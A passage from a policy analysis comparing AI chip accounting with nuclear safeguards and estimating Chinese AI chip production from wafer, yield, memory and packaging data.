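A few months later Japan revised its figures, saying that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg was stuck in the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg had decayed into another element, americium. That left 59 kg unaccounted for, still about seven significant quantities. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the waste figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

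The IAEA had arranged with Japan in 1996 to sample the waste tanks. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the agency said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material. That confidence may well be justified, but it was based on a better estimate of the waste and on the IAEA's other evidence. A material balance with an error this large could not have ruled out a diversion by itself.

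Another plant at Tokai-mura, which made reactor fuel, could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Plutonium powder had collected inside the equipment, and the operator's instruments could measure it only to within about 15%. The operator eventually spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing the equipment, which brought the unaccounted-for amount below 10 kg.

At the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in Britain, a pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, almost 24 significant quantities. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first warning came from the plant's accountants, who noticed in March 2005 that the plant was measuring less material than the incoming fuel should have contained. The leak had begun eight months earlier, and staff needed another month to confirm it, although the goal was to detect the loss of a single significant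 quantity within one month.

These plants all handled plutonium as liquid or powder, but Japan also made a large error with solid fuel assemblies, which are easy to count. *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2014) reports that Japan's public declarations for 2011 and 2012 left out 640 kg of plutonium in fresh fuel, or 80 significant quantities. Workers had loaded the fuel into a reactor in March 2011, so it no longer appeared among the fresh fuel at power plants. But the reactor was still shut down at the end of 2012, and the fuel was unused on both reporting dates. A change of category had removed it from the published total. These declarations are voluntary and separate from safeguards reports, so the error doesn't mean that inspectors had lost track of the fuel.

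### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. Inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the accounts in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. At Tarmiya, Iraq had installed equipment that separated uranium isotopes with electromagnets, a method the Manhattan Project had used in the 1940s. Iraq had also done some of the secret work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

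Measuring the declared fuel more accurately would not have exposed any of this. The treaty gave the IAEA responsibility for all of Iraq's nuclear material, but in practice inspectors mostly checked what Iraq had declared.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme to test whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state with a protocol reports on activities that the ordinary accounts leave out, such as uranium mining and the manufacture of certain nuclear equipment. Inspectors can visit more places and wipe surfaces there with clean cloths. Laboratories can then identify particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which may reveal work that ended long before the visit.

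The protocol changes what the IAEA can conclude. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, summarises results from the early 2020s in which the IAEA found that all nuclear material in 72 countries remained in peaceful use. For 45 countries that had full safeguards but no protocol in force, the IAEA could vouch only for the declared material. Lyman notes that the IAEA's own head of safeguards conceded that even the protocol's extra powers could not guarantee the discovery of every secret site.

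### Estimating a rival's stock from outside

The United States had to estimate foreign nuclear stocks long before there were inspectors. In 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered a secret worldwide survey of uranium deposits. A subsidiary of the chemical company Union Carbide searched the geological literature and sent out field teams. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a joint trust to buy uranium ore, mainly from the rich Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. By the end of 1945 Groves estimated that the trust controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium.

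The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, though Groves had believed that it lacked good ore and might need as long as 20 years to build one. Soviet teams had seized about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945. The Soviet Union then mined uranium in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, and at home it mined poor deposits that a commercial company would have left alone. Groves had a fairly good picture of the ore on the market, but he underestimated how far a determined state would go to get ore elsewhere. Analysts could similarly underestimate a country that cannot buy the best chipmaking tools, if its government is willing to pay for older tools and accept a high share of defective chips.

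American and British intelligence also watched other inputs. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping purified calcium to the Soviet Union, which used it to make uranium metal. The shipments gave analysts a clue to the scale of Soviet uranium production. Analysts use the same reasoning when they estimate chip output from the supply of memory or packaging.

Krypton-85 gave analysts a way to measure the plutonium programme more directly. This radioactive gas builds up in reactor fuel and escapes when a plant cuts up and dissolves the fuel to extract plutonium. It hardly reacts with anything, so it is difficult to trap, and it has a half-life of almost 11 years, so it spreads through the whole atmosphere. American analysts could estimate the total from air samples, subtract the releases they knew about and attribute the rest to the Soviet Union. In simplified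 form, after a correction for decay:

$$P = \frac{K_{\text{air}} - K_{\text{known}}}{k}$$

where $P$ is the Soviet plutonium extracted, $K_{\text{air}}$ the krypton released worldwide, $K_{\text{known}}$ the part released by known plants and $k$ the krypton released per kilogram of plutonium.

The subtraction magnifies relative errors. In a hypothetical case, total releases are 100 units, give or take 5, and known releases are 60, give or take 6, which leaves 40. If the two errors are independent, they combine to about 8, so the estimate is uncertain by about 20%, even though neither measurement was uncertain by more than 10%. The value of $k$ adds uncertainty because it depends on the fuel type and how long the fuel stayed in the reactor.

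Analysts face the same problem when they subtract known chip sales from production to estimate smuggling, and it is worse for chips because smuggled chips are a much smaller share of the total than Soviet krypton was. If production is 10 million chips, give or take 5%, the error could be as large as 500,000 chips.

### Where the analogy holds

Chips are much easier to measure than plutonium solution. They are solid items with serial numbers, so an inspector can tell whether a rack holds 72 or 71 without a laboratory. A data centre resembles a store of sealed fuel assemblies, where a discrepancy in the accounts needs an explanation.

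Comparing serial numbers can also reveal substitutions that a simple count would miss. If a data centre has lost 5,000 listed chips and installed 5,000 unlisted ones, the count still matches, but the comparison reveals both changes. The IAEA lists borrowing material from another plant during an inspection as one way to hide a diversion. Chip owners could borrow chips in the same way, and serial numbers would make this harder. Inspectors would need a way to check that a chip matches its label, just as nuclear inspectors have to watch for dummy fuel assemblies.

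The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than that for nuclear goods. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI hardware with the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. Each type of nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. An inspectorate could make a good first record of most of the world's chips at a few packaging plants.

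Matching shipments with receipts would also carry over well. If Taiwan reported sending 50,000 chips to Malaysia and Malaysia reported receiving 42,000, officials would know which route to investigate. Commercial secrecy may be manageable. At a state's request, the IAEA can draw a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process step. A chip inspectorate could similarly check what enters and leaves a data hall without studying its layout.

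### Where it breaks down

Far more chips are in commercial use than there are containers of plutonium. Owners move chips between sites, return faulty ones and sell old ones, usually for legitimate reasons. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on the few plants that have dangerous material, but chip inspectors would have to track a product that any company may want to buy.

Chips also give off no radiation, and wiping the shelves of an emptied warehouse with a cloth would not reveal that it had held 10,000 of them. Running chips use a lot of electricity and give off heat, so a large site is hard to hide completely. But climate simulations and other heavy computing also use a lot of power, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training. Five thousand H100s, with their servers and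 cooling, need about 7 megawatts, which would not stand out at an industrial site.

Chips become outdated within years, so old mistakes in chip accounts matter less over time. Plutonium that went unaccounted for in 1980 is still dangerous today, since its main isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years, but a cluster smuggled in 2023 will be poorly suited to AI training by 2030. The fast turnover also means that inspectors would have to record an enormous number of retired chips, and an owner who had diverted chips could easily claim to have scrapped them.

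Chips can be misused without being moved. Someone has to take plutonium out of the civilian process to make a bomb, but a data centre operator could train a prohibited model overnight on chips that stay in their registered locations. Inspectors could not detect this even with a perfect record of where every chip is.

There is no agreed significant quantity for chips, either. The 8 kg figure comes from the physics of a bomb and hardly changes. For chips, the number depends on what a government fears, how long the chips run and how efficient the training methods are. The revoked American reporting rule used a threshold equal to about 50,500 H100s in one data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips, because several such sites could train a model together over a network.

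Five thousand H100s are a useful cluster on their own. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they perform about 2 × 10^18 operations per second and would take about 58 days to reach 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25 operations according to Belfield, would take them about four months. That much compute is well below the frontier in 2026, but it may be enough to train a specialised military or cyber system.

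Any such figure would need regular revision. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest lowering a compute threshold whenever a new model matches an earlier one's test results with less computing. If the computing needed for a given result halved each year, a significant quantity of 5,000 chips would fall to 625 in three years. Inspectors would then have to keep records eight times as precise to provide the same assurance.

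### A toy chip balance

Suppose a country has agreed to declare all its AI chips, and a cluster of 5,000 H100s counts as one significant quantity. After a year its account looks like this:

| Entry (all numbers invented) | H100s |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400,000 |
| Additions (imports and home production) | +150,000 |
| Removals (exports and scrapped chips) | −50,000 |
| Stock according to the records | 500,000 |
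| Stock that inspectors find | 495,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 5,000 |

The gap is 1% of the recorded stock and could have many innocent explanations. Technicians may have scrapped dead chips without telling the accounts department, or a supplier may have replaced faulty servers while the old serial numbers stayed on the list. But the missing chips could also make up a complete cluster in an undeclared building.

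Unlike an operator with missing plutonium solution, the inspectors have a list of 5,000 serial numbers. They can check when each chip last appeared in a maintenance log, who signed for it and whether the manufacturer took it back. If most of the missing chips belonged to one owner and disappeared in the same week, theft or diversion would look more likely than sloppy bookkeeping.

Inspectors can detect a 1% shortfall in the listed chips by checking a random sample. If 1% are missing and the inspectors pick $n$ from the list at random, the chance that they find every one in place is $0.99^n$. This falls to 10% at $n = 229$, so about 230 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The IAEA's 2001 glossary uses 90% as its "high" detection probability.

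The small sample is only useful if the records normally contain almost no errors. If 1% of entries are always wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 230 will usually contain a couple of errors whether or not anyone has diverted a cluster. To distinguish the usual 1% from the 2% that a diversion would produce, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, inspectors need roughly 1,200 checks. They also need to know the usual error rate, which an owner planning a diversion has a reason to inflate beforehand by keeping inaccurate records.

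Countries with more chips need more accurate records. One significant quantity (5,000 chips) is 0.05% of a stock of 10 million. If that many were missing, inspectors would need about 4,600 random checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. A 1% error in the records would amount to 100,000 chips, or 20 significant quantities.

The calculation also assumes that the missing chips were once on the list. If smugglers bring in 5,000 chips that nobody declares, the recorded additions and the stock that inspectors find are both too low by 5,000, so the account still balances. Iraq's declared nuclear accounts could balance for the same reason. Only information from outside the accounts, such as production records, foreign sales or a tip from an employee, would reveal the extra chips.

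### Proposals for chip accounts and the objections to them

Scher and Thiergart describe a system for chips that closely follows the nuclear model. States would declare their AI chips, inspectors would visit data centres to count them, and cameras would show whether any were later removed. Technical location checks on the chips could later replace some of the visits. They favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres because the supply chain is narrow and small sites can work together. They argue that physical inspections could start right away if governments allowed access.

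To deal with misuse on site, Scher and Thiergart propose a second set of accounts, in chip-hours. A data centre would record what its chips did and show that the unexplained hours were too few for a prohibited training run. Inspectors could rerun part of the declared work to check the record. But a small error matters here too. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year. At the same 40% of peak speed, one percent of that is enough for about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, more than half the compute used to train GPT-4. Both sides would also have to trust the data centre that does the rerunning, which Scher and Thiergart admit is a lot to ask.

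Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA and an agreement that would let only compliant states import the most advanced chips, supported by a chip registry and random audits. This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which states accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian technology. He acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if more computing stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer chips or across many small sites. Al Ramiah and colleagues would go further and use a registry, custody records and production quotas to stop training runs above a set size.

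Ansari argues that chip monitoring should aim for the same standard as the IAEA's seals, which need to show inspectors when someone has broken them but don't need to be unbreakable. His reason is that a determined state could probably defeat any device in its possession. His objection is that the devices treaty verification needs most, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. By then chip production may be less concentrated than it is now. Ordinary counting, seals and cameras don't depend on these devices, so the delay weakens the case for metering chip use more than the case for a basic stock account.

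Cooperation is a harder problem. The team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho credited its success mainly to "open and full cooperation" among the IAEA, the Japanese government and the operator. Lyman points out that even a very sophisticated system will probably fail without that cooperation, and safeguards matter most where it is missing. A US-China agreement to limit AI chips would start with much less trust.

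The United States and China have never accepted full nuclear accounting. As nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they let the IAEA apply safeguards only at selected civilian facilities. So for 2024 the IAEA could confirm only that the safeguarded material at those facilities had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards by the agreed procedure, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Belfield's import condition might persuade a country that depends on foreign chips to open its data centres. It gives the United States much less reason to do so, because American companies design most of those chips, and China would have less reason to comply as its own chip factories improved.

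## Estimating how many AI chips are made

No inspectors count chips at Chinese factories, so other governments have to estimate production from outside. Analysts start with the number of silicon wafers a factory processes and work out how many working processors those wafers contain. They then check whether the chipmaker has enough memory and packaging capacity to finish the processors.

### From wafers to working dies

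Modern factories use wafers 300 mm across and print as many copies of the processor, or dies, on each one as will fit. The standard formula for the number of candidate dies is

$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4A} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2A}}$$

where $d$ is the wafer's diameter and $A$ is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second removes the incomplete dies around the edge, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. For a die of 800 mm², close to the largest that chipmakers can print in one piece, this gives

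$$N = \frac{70{,}686}{800} - \frac{942.5}{40} = 88.4 - 23.6 = 64.8,$$

or 64 whole dies.

Many of them won't work. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, the yield (the share of dies without one) shrinks exponentially as dies get larger:

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $D$ is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI illustrates this with one of Huawei's phone processors, which measures 137 mm². If 70% of those worked, the same factory would get a yield of only 12% from an 800 mm² die. The table extends that example to the dies in Huawei's AI chips.

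| Die | Area | Candidates per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% (assumed) | 321 |
| Ascend 950 die | about 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 |
| Ascend 910C die | about 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the size limit | 800 mm² | 64 | 12% | 8 |

The 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, and its successor, the 950, each contain two dies. On these assumptions, one wafer supplies enough dies for 7 of the older chips or 25 of the newer ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the die to get more chips from each wafer, because it now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

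The smaller die lowers the 950's performance. McGuire points out in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the 950 has a lower total processing performance than the 910C. He takes this as a possible sign that SMIC is struggling to make advanced AI chips.

Published yields for Chinese AI chips vary a lot. Morgan Stanley assumed a 30% yield for the single-die Ascend 910B in 2025 and expected 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware reports about 20% for chips that SMIC makes for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. That figure counts a die as a failure if it misses its speed or voltage target, even though Cambricon might be able to sell it as a slower product. Analysts who count such dies differently could report different yields for the same wafer.

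### The smallest capacity sets the output

A good die still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and a place on a packaging line. Yearly output is therefore the smallest of three capacities:

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{W N Y}{k},\ \frac{H}{h},\ P\right)$$

Here $W$ is the number of wafers started in a year, $k$ the dies per chip, $H$ the supply of HBM stacks, $h$ the stacks per chip and $P$ the number of chips the packaging lines can assemble. Some chips fail during packaging, which reduces the total further.

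Suppose a company starts 10,000 wafers a month for a chip with a single 800 mm² die. Each chip needs six HBM stacks. Each year, the company can buy 18 million stacks and package 4 million chips.

| Yield | Good dies | Chips the memory allows | Chips the packaging allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.9 million | 3 million | 4 million | 0.9 million |
| 30% | 2.3 million | 3 million | 4 million | 2.3 million |
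| 70% | 5.4 million | 3 million | 4 million | 3 million |

Raising the yield from 30% to 70% more than doubles the supply of good dies, but output grows by only 30% because the memory runs out. An analyst who looked only at wafers would overestimate output by almost 80%.

Estimates of annual chip production also depend on how long chips take to make. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a new wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited by Tom's Hardware. At that pace, a wafer that SMIC starts in May becomes a finished chip the following January and counts toward the next year's total.

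Analysts can also overestimate a fast-growing factory's annual output by multiplying its December output by twelve. Epoch AI treats forecasts of Chinese HBM capacity as year-end rates and allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip. Together, these adjustments cut its 2026 estimate for Huawei chips with Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

### What limited world output in 2026

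Packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in 2023. By 2026, packaging was "tight but easing", according to SemiAnalysis, and CNAS identifies wafers and memory as the tightest constraints.

The wafer shortage was worst for TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the process used for Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and Google's newest TPUs. TSMC was using about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025. By the end of the year it was using close to 100% or more, partly by delaying maintenance. In November 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for advanced capacity was about three times what the company could supply.

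Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money. HBM also takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so each gigabyte of HBM displaces several gigabytes of memory for phones and laptops.

The limit differed between companies. Industry analysts lowered their forecast of Google's 2026 production from 4 million chips to 3 million, reportedly because Google could not get enough packaging capacity.

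A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so most of the factories that will supply chips in 2028 are already running or under construction. This makes world output easier to forecast than demand.

### Where the inputs come from

Analysts can measure some inputs directly, but they have to guess the ones that matter most.

| Input | Main evidence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Die size, memory and manufacturer | Teardowns of purchased chips, published specifications | Firm for the chips examined |
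| Wafer capacity | Equipment sales, customs data, factory construction, analysts' reports | Rough |
| Share of wafers used for AI chips | Analysts' industry contacts, leaked company plans | Mostly a guess |
| Yield | Leaks and comparisons with similar processes | Mostly a guess |
| HBM supply | Sellers' accounts, trade data, analysts' reports | Fair for legal sales, a guess for smuggling |
| Chips produced or sold | Company filings | Firm if the company reports units |

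Company filings are the best evidence where they exist. Cambricon's annual report gives its 2025 production as 127,673 units, including small chips for use outside data centres. Epoch AI uses the company's revenue figures to exclude those chips and estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 AI chips. Huawei is privately owned and publishes no production figure.

For most companies, analysts estimate the number of chips by dividing revenue by an estimated price. Epoch AI tested this method against Nvidia's own disclosures up to October 2025. It estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, while Nvidia reported 4 million, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, while Nvidia reported 3 million. The Blackwell error of about 15%, for the industry's best-documented seller, suggests that similar estimates for secretive companies could be much further off.

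A teardown can prove that a chipmaker is able to make a certain kind of chip, but not how many it makes or throws away. In December 2025, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone and found that SMIC had made the phone's processor with an improved version of its earlier process, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025).

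Customs data and equipment sales can show that machines entered China, but they are less useful for working out which factory received a machine and what the machine makes. Intelligence agencies may be able to fill some of these gaps with intercepted messages or sources inside the companies. Outsiders can't judge how well the agencies do this, because officials who publish an estimate rarely explain how they reached it.

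### Does SMIC have enough wafers?

SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. "Advanced" means 7 nanometres or better, and Nvidia last used the 7-nanometre generation for its A100 in 2020. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a report from the think tank CSIS that SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025.

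At Morgan Stanley's yield figure of 30%, a wafer gives 24 good dies of the size used in the 910C. If SMIC used all 45,000 wafers a month for these dies, it would get about 13 million good dies a year, enough for 6.5 million 910Cs at two dies each. In practice, SMIC uses most of its advanced capacity for other products, such as phone processors, which are smaller and more profitable.

Huawei needs only a small share of that capacity. Making one million good dies a year would take about 3,500 wafers a month, or 8% of the total. The share would be 13% at the 18% yield in the table above, and about 3% at a 70% yield. Patel and colleagues also conclude that SMIC could make over a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity.

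Their claim that up to 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month" can't be right as written. That many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of this size, even if every die works. "Millions" makes sense as a yearly total.

Huawei also had a large stock of foreign dies. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for it through intermediaries, in violation of US export controls. Based on SemiAnalysis's shipment figures, that was enough for all the Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 2025. Those chips would have required about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging.

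SMIC was also making Ascend dies, and Patel and colleagues expected it to have ample capacity by the end of 2025. But the number of dies SMIC made can't be inferred from shipments because, according to McGuire, nearly all 910Bs and 910Cs may have contained TSMC dies.

### The HBM stockpile

If wafers were plentiful, memory probably limited chip production. The US government announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that month, and that China's total stockpile was 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

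Epoch AI used that total to estimate what Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million. By then Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Allowing for a packaging yield of 80%, those chips used up

$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 4 + 610{,}000 \times 8}{0.8} = 7.6 \text{ million stacks.}$$

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses.

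This result depends heavily on two assumptions that nobody outside Huawei can check. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it had enough left for only about 150,000 chips. Lowering the packaging yield to 70% has almost the same effect.

Smuggled memory is even harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues allege that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, sent HBM to China attached to chips that didn't work. Both companies publish their monthly revenue, so Epoch AI treats any unusual increase as smuggling and assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price, $100 million of unexplained revenue would correspond to enough memory for about 52,000 910Cs, before packaging losses, compared with 39,000 at $20 per gigabyte. The extra revenue might have come from legal business, and Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative.

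### Why estimates of Chinese output disagree

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the Commerce Department's 2025 estimate of 200,000 Ascend chips at a congressional hearing that June, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cites people familiar with Huawei's plans as saying that the company planned to produce as many as 1.6 million dies in 2026. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* adds that the plan included 600,000 910Cs.

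| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (910Cs with Chinese HBM) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Huawei's reported plan | – | up to 1.6 million dies |

Much of the gap for 2025 may arise because the sources count different things. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as saying that "production capacity" would be "at or below 200,000". If he meant only chips made entirely in China, as Epoch AI suspects, he could be right even though Huawei shipped 800,000, because most of those could have contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. Patel and colleagues take him to mean total output and call the number "significantly off the mark".

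McGuire describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published its figure of 805,000 three months earlier. He says SemiAnalysis estimated only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to its forecast for 2026. He may have used an older forecast or confused the two years. The mistake doesn't affect his main conclusion, since even in his high case Huawei made about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025.

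The estimates for 2026 differ mainly over memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of the year. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for at most 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million without the memory shortage.

Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million chips breaks down by the memory they use. The last column follows from each chip's speed.

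| Chip | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The 430,000 910Cs include about 150,000 from stockpiled memory that Huawei could save for 2026 because it had used smuggled HBM the year before.

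For Chinese HBM, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is close to Patel and colleagues' 250,000 to 300,000. But half of Epoch AI's estimate of total output comes from Huawei's 950PR, which doesn't appear to use HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered chips with slower memory but thought them unsuitable for leading models or for running models on a large scale. Huawei apparently found a narrower use for them. It designed the 950PR for the stage when a model reads a user's request, which depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does. SemiAnalysis's estimate of the memory supply may have been about right, but the change in chip design made it a poor guide to total output.

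Huawei's plan for 1.6 million dies would produce 800,000 chips at two dies per chip, far fewer than Epoch AI's 1.5 million. The plan also includes dies already in stock, so some of its 2026 output may have left a Taiwanese factory in 2024.

Other estimates for 2026 are lower. Tang and Tran cite researchers who expected Chinese factories to make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents at 8-bit speeds. Epoch AI's total would fall to about 500,000 without the 950PR, so much of the difference may depend on whether that chip counts as advanced.

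All of these forecasts show Huawei far behind. Epoch AI forecasts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and at no more than 6% at the top of its error range. That is precise enough to judge who is ahead, but not for the SCALE Act's production test, which could depend on much smaller differences.

### Watching tools and parts

A government could get earlier warning by tracking purchases of the machines that make chips. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, after buying almost none in 2022. That made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Spending on this scale is good evidence that a company plans to make its own chips, but it doesn't show how many of them will be for AI.

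Lithography machines have the same problem. Patel and colleagues say that ASML's NXT:1980 can make 7-nanometre chips, and that ASML can legally sell it to some SMIC plants because the rules treat it as a tool for older chips. A count of these machines could set a rough upper limit on SMIC's wafer capacity, but it wouldn't show what share of that capacity goes to Ascend dies or how many of those dies work.

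Stockpiling also weakens the link between equipment sales and chip output. Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American equipment controls about six months late, or not at all, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of tools. A surge in sales could therefore mean that a new factory is about to open or that companies are storing tools for later. The delay was still a concern in July 2026, when Representative Young Kim raised the alignment of equipment controls at a hearing with Kessler (Office of Rep. Young Kim, press release, 2026).

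Orders for spare parts may be a better guide to what equipment is running, because parts wear out with use. A plant that suddenly doubled its orders would probably be processing more wafers, unless it was stockpiling parts too. The servicing permissions in the MATCH Act could give Commerce some of this information, but they wouldn't cover every supplier. Patel and colleagues note that VAT Group, a Swiss company that makes critical components for chipmaking tools, could keep shipping to China because Switzerland has no matching controls.

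The most useful tools to watch are probably those for stacking and joining dies, since AI chips depend heavily on them. Epoch AI found that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. These machines are important for Huawei's plan to stack processor dies, first in phones and from 2030 in its AI chips. Epoch AI calls the sales figures a noisy signal, and EV Group, which makes another key type of bonding machine, publishes no accounts.

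The most important number for the next few years is how much of its capacity CXMT gives to HBM. SemiAnalysis expects this to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. To switch ordinary memory lines to HBM, CXMT needs extra equipment to make the vertical connections through each stack, so purchases of that equipment would be an early sign of growth. But some of this work could take place elsewhere, because Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building their own capacity for it.

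### Are raw materials worth tracking?

Chipmakers can't work without very pure silicon, gases and light-sensitive chemicals, so tracking their purchases of these raw materials could help check an estimate of total wafer production. Early nuclear intelligence analysts used this approach when they tracked uranium ore and calcium.

But uranium had few large uses outside the nuclear industry, whereas these materials go into almost every kind of chip. At a 30% yield, Huawei would need only 3,500 more SMIC wafers a month to make another million Ascend dies a year. That increase would be hard to spot among SMIC's 45,000 advanced wafers, let alone among the much larger number that Chinese factories use to make chips for cars, phones and appliances. If SMIC raised its yield from 30% to 60%, it could double its output of good dies without buying any more silicon.

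Scher and Thiergart would begin tracking at the fabrication plants, where AI chips first become distinct products. That seems a better place to start counting chips than mines or chemical works. Packaging materials are somewhat more specific to AI, but processors for laptops and ordinary servers also use many of them.

Protecting their own supply gives governments another reason to track materials. China cut off shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets to the United States during the dispute over chip controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that resuming Nvidia's sales to China was necessary to restart those shipments, according to Patel and colleagues. A record of US stocks and suppliers of these materials would have shown how long US factories could keep running without the shipments, but it would not have helped count Huawei's chips.

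## Estimating who holds the chips

Production estimates don't show who ends up with the chips. Analysts can estimate this by dividing chip designers' sales among the buyers, or by finding data centres and working out how many chips each one has the power and cooling to run. The two methods share some inputs but tend to go wrong in different ways, so a large gap between their results is worth investigating.

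### Counting from sales

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips each customer buys, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data starts from revenue. Nvidia has disclosed several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each of those customers contributes. The average of their estimates for Microsoft is 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data centres brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and Microsoft presumably buys few gaming cards, so Microsoft accounted for about 22% (19/88) of the data centre revenue.

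The largest customers also get discounts, and therefore more chips per dollar. If buyers with a share $h$ of the market pay a fraction $d$ less than everyone else, they receive

$$\frac{1 - hd}{1 - d}$$

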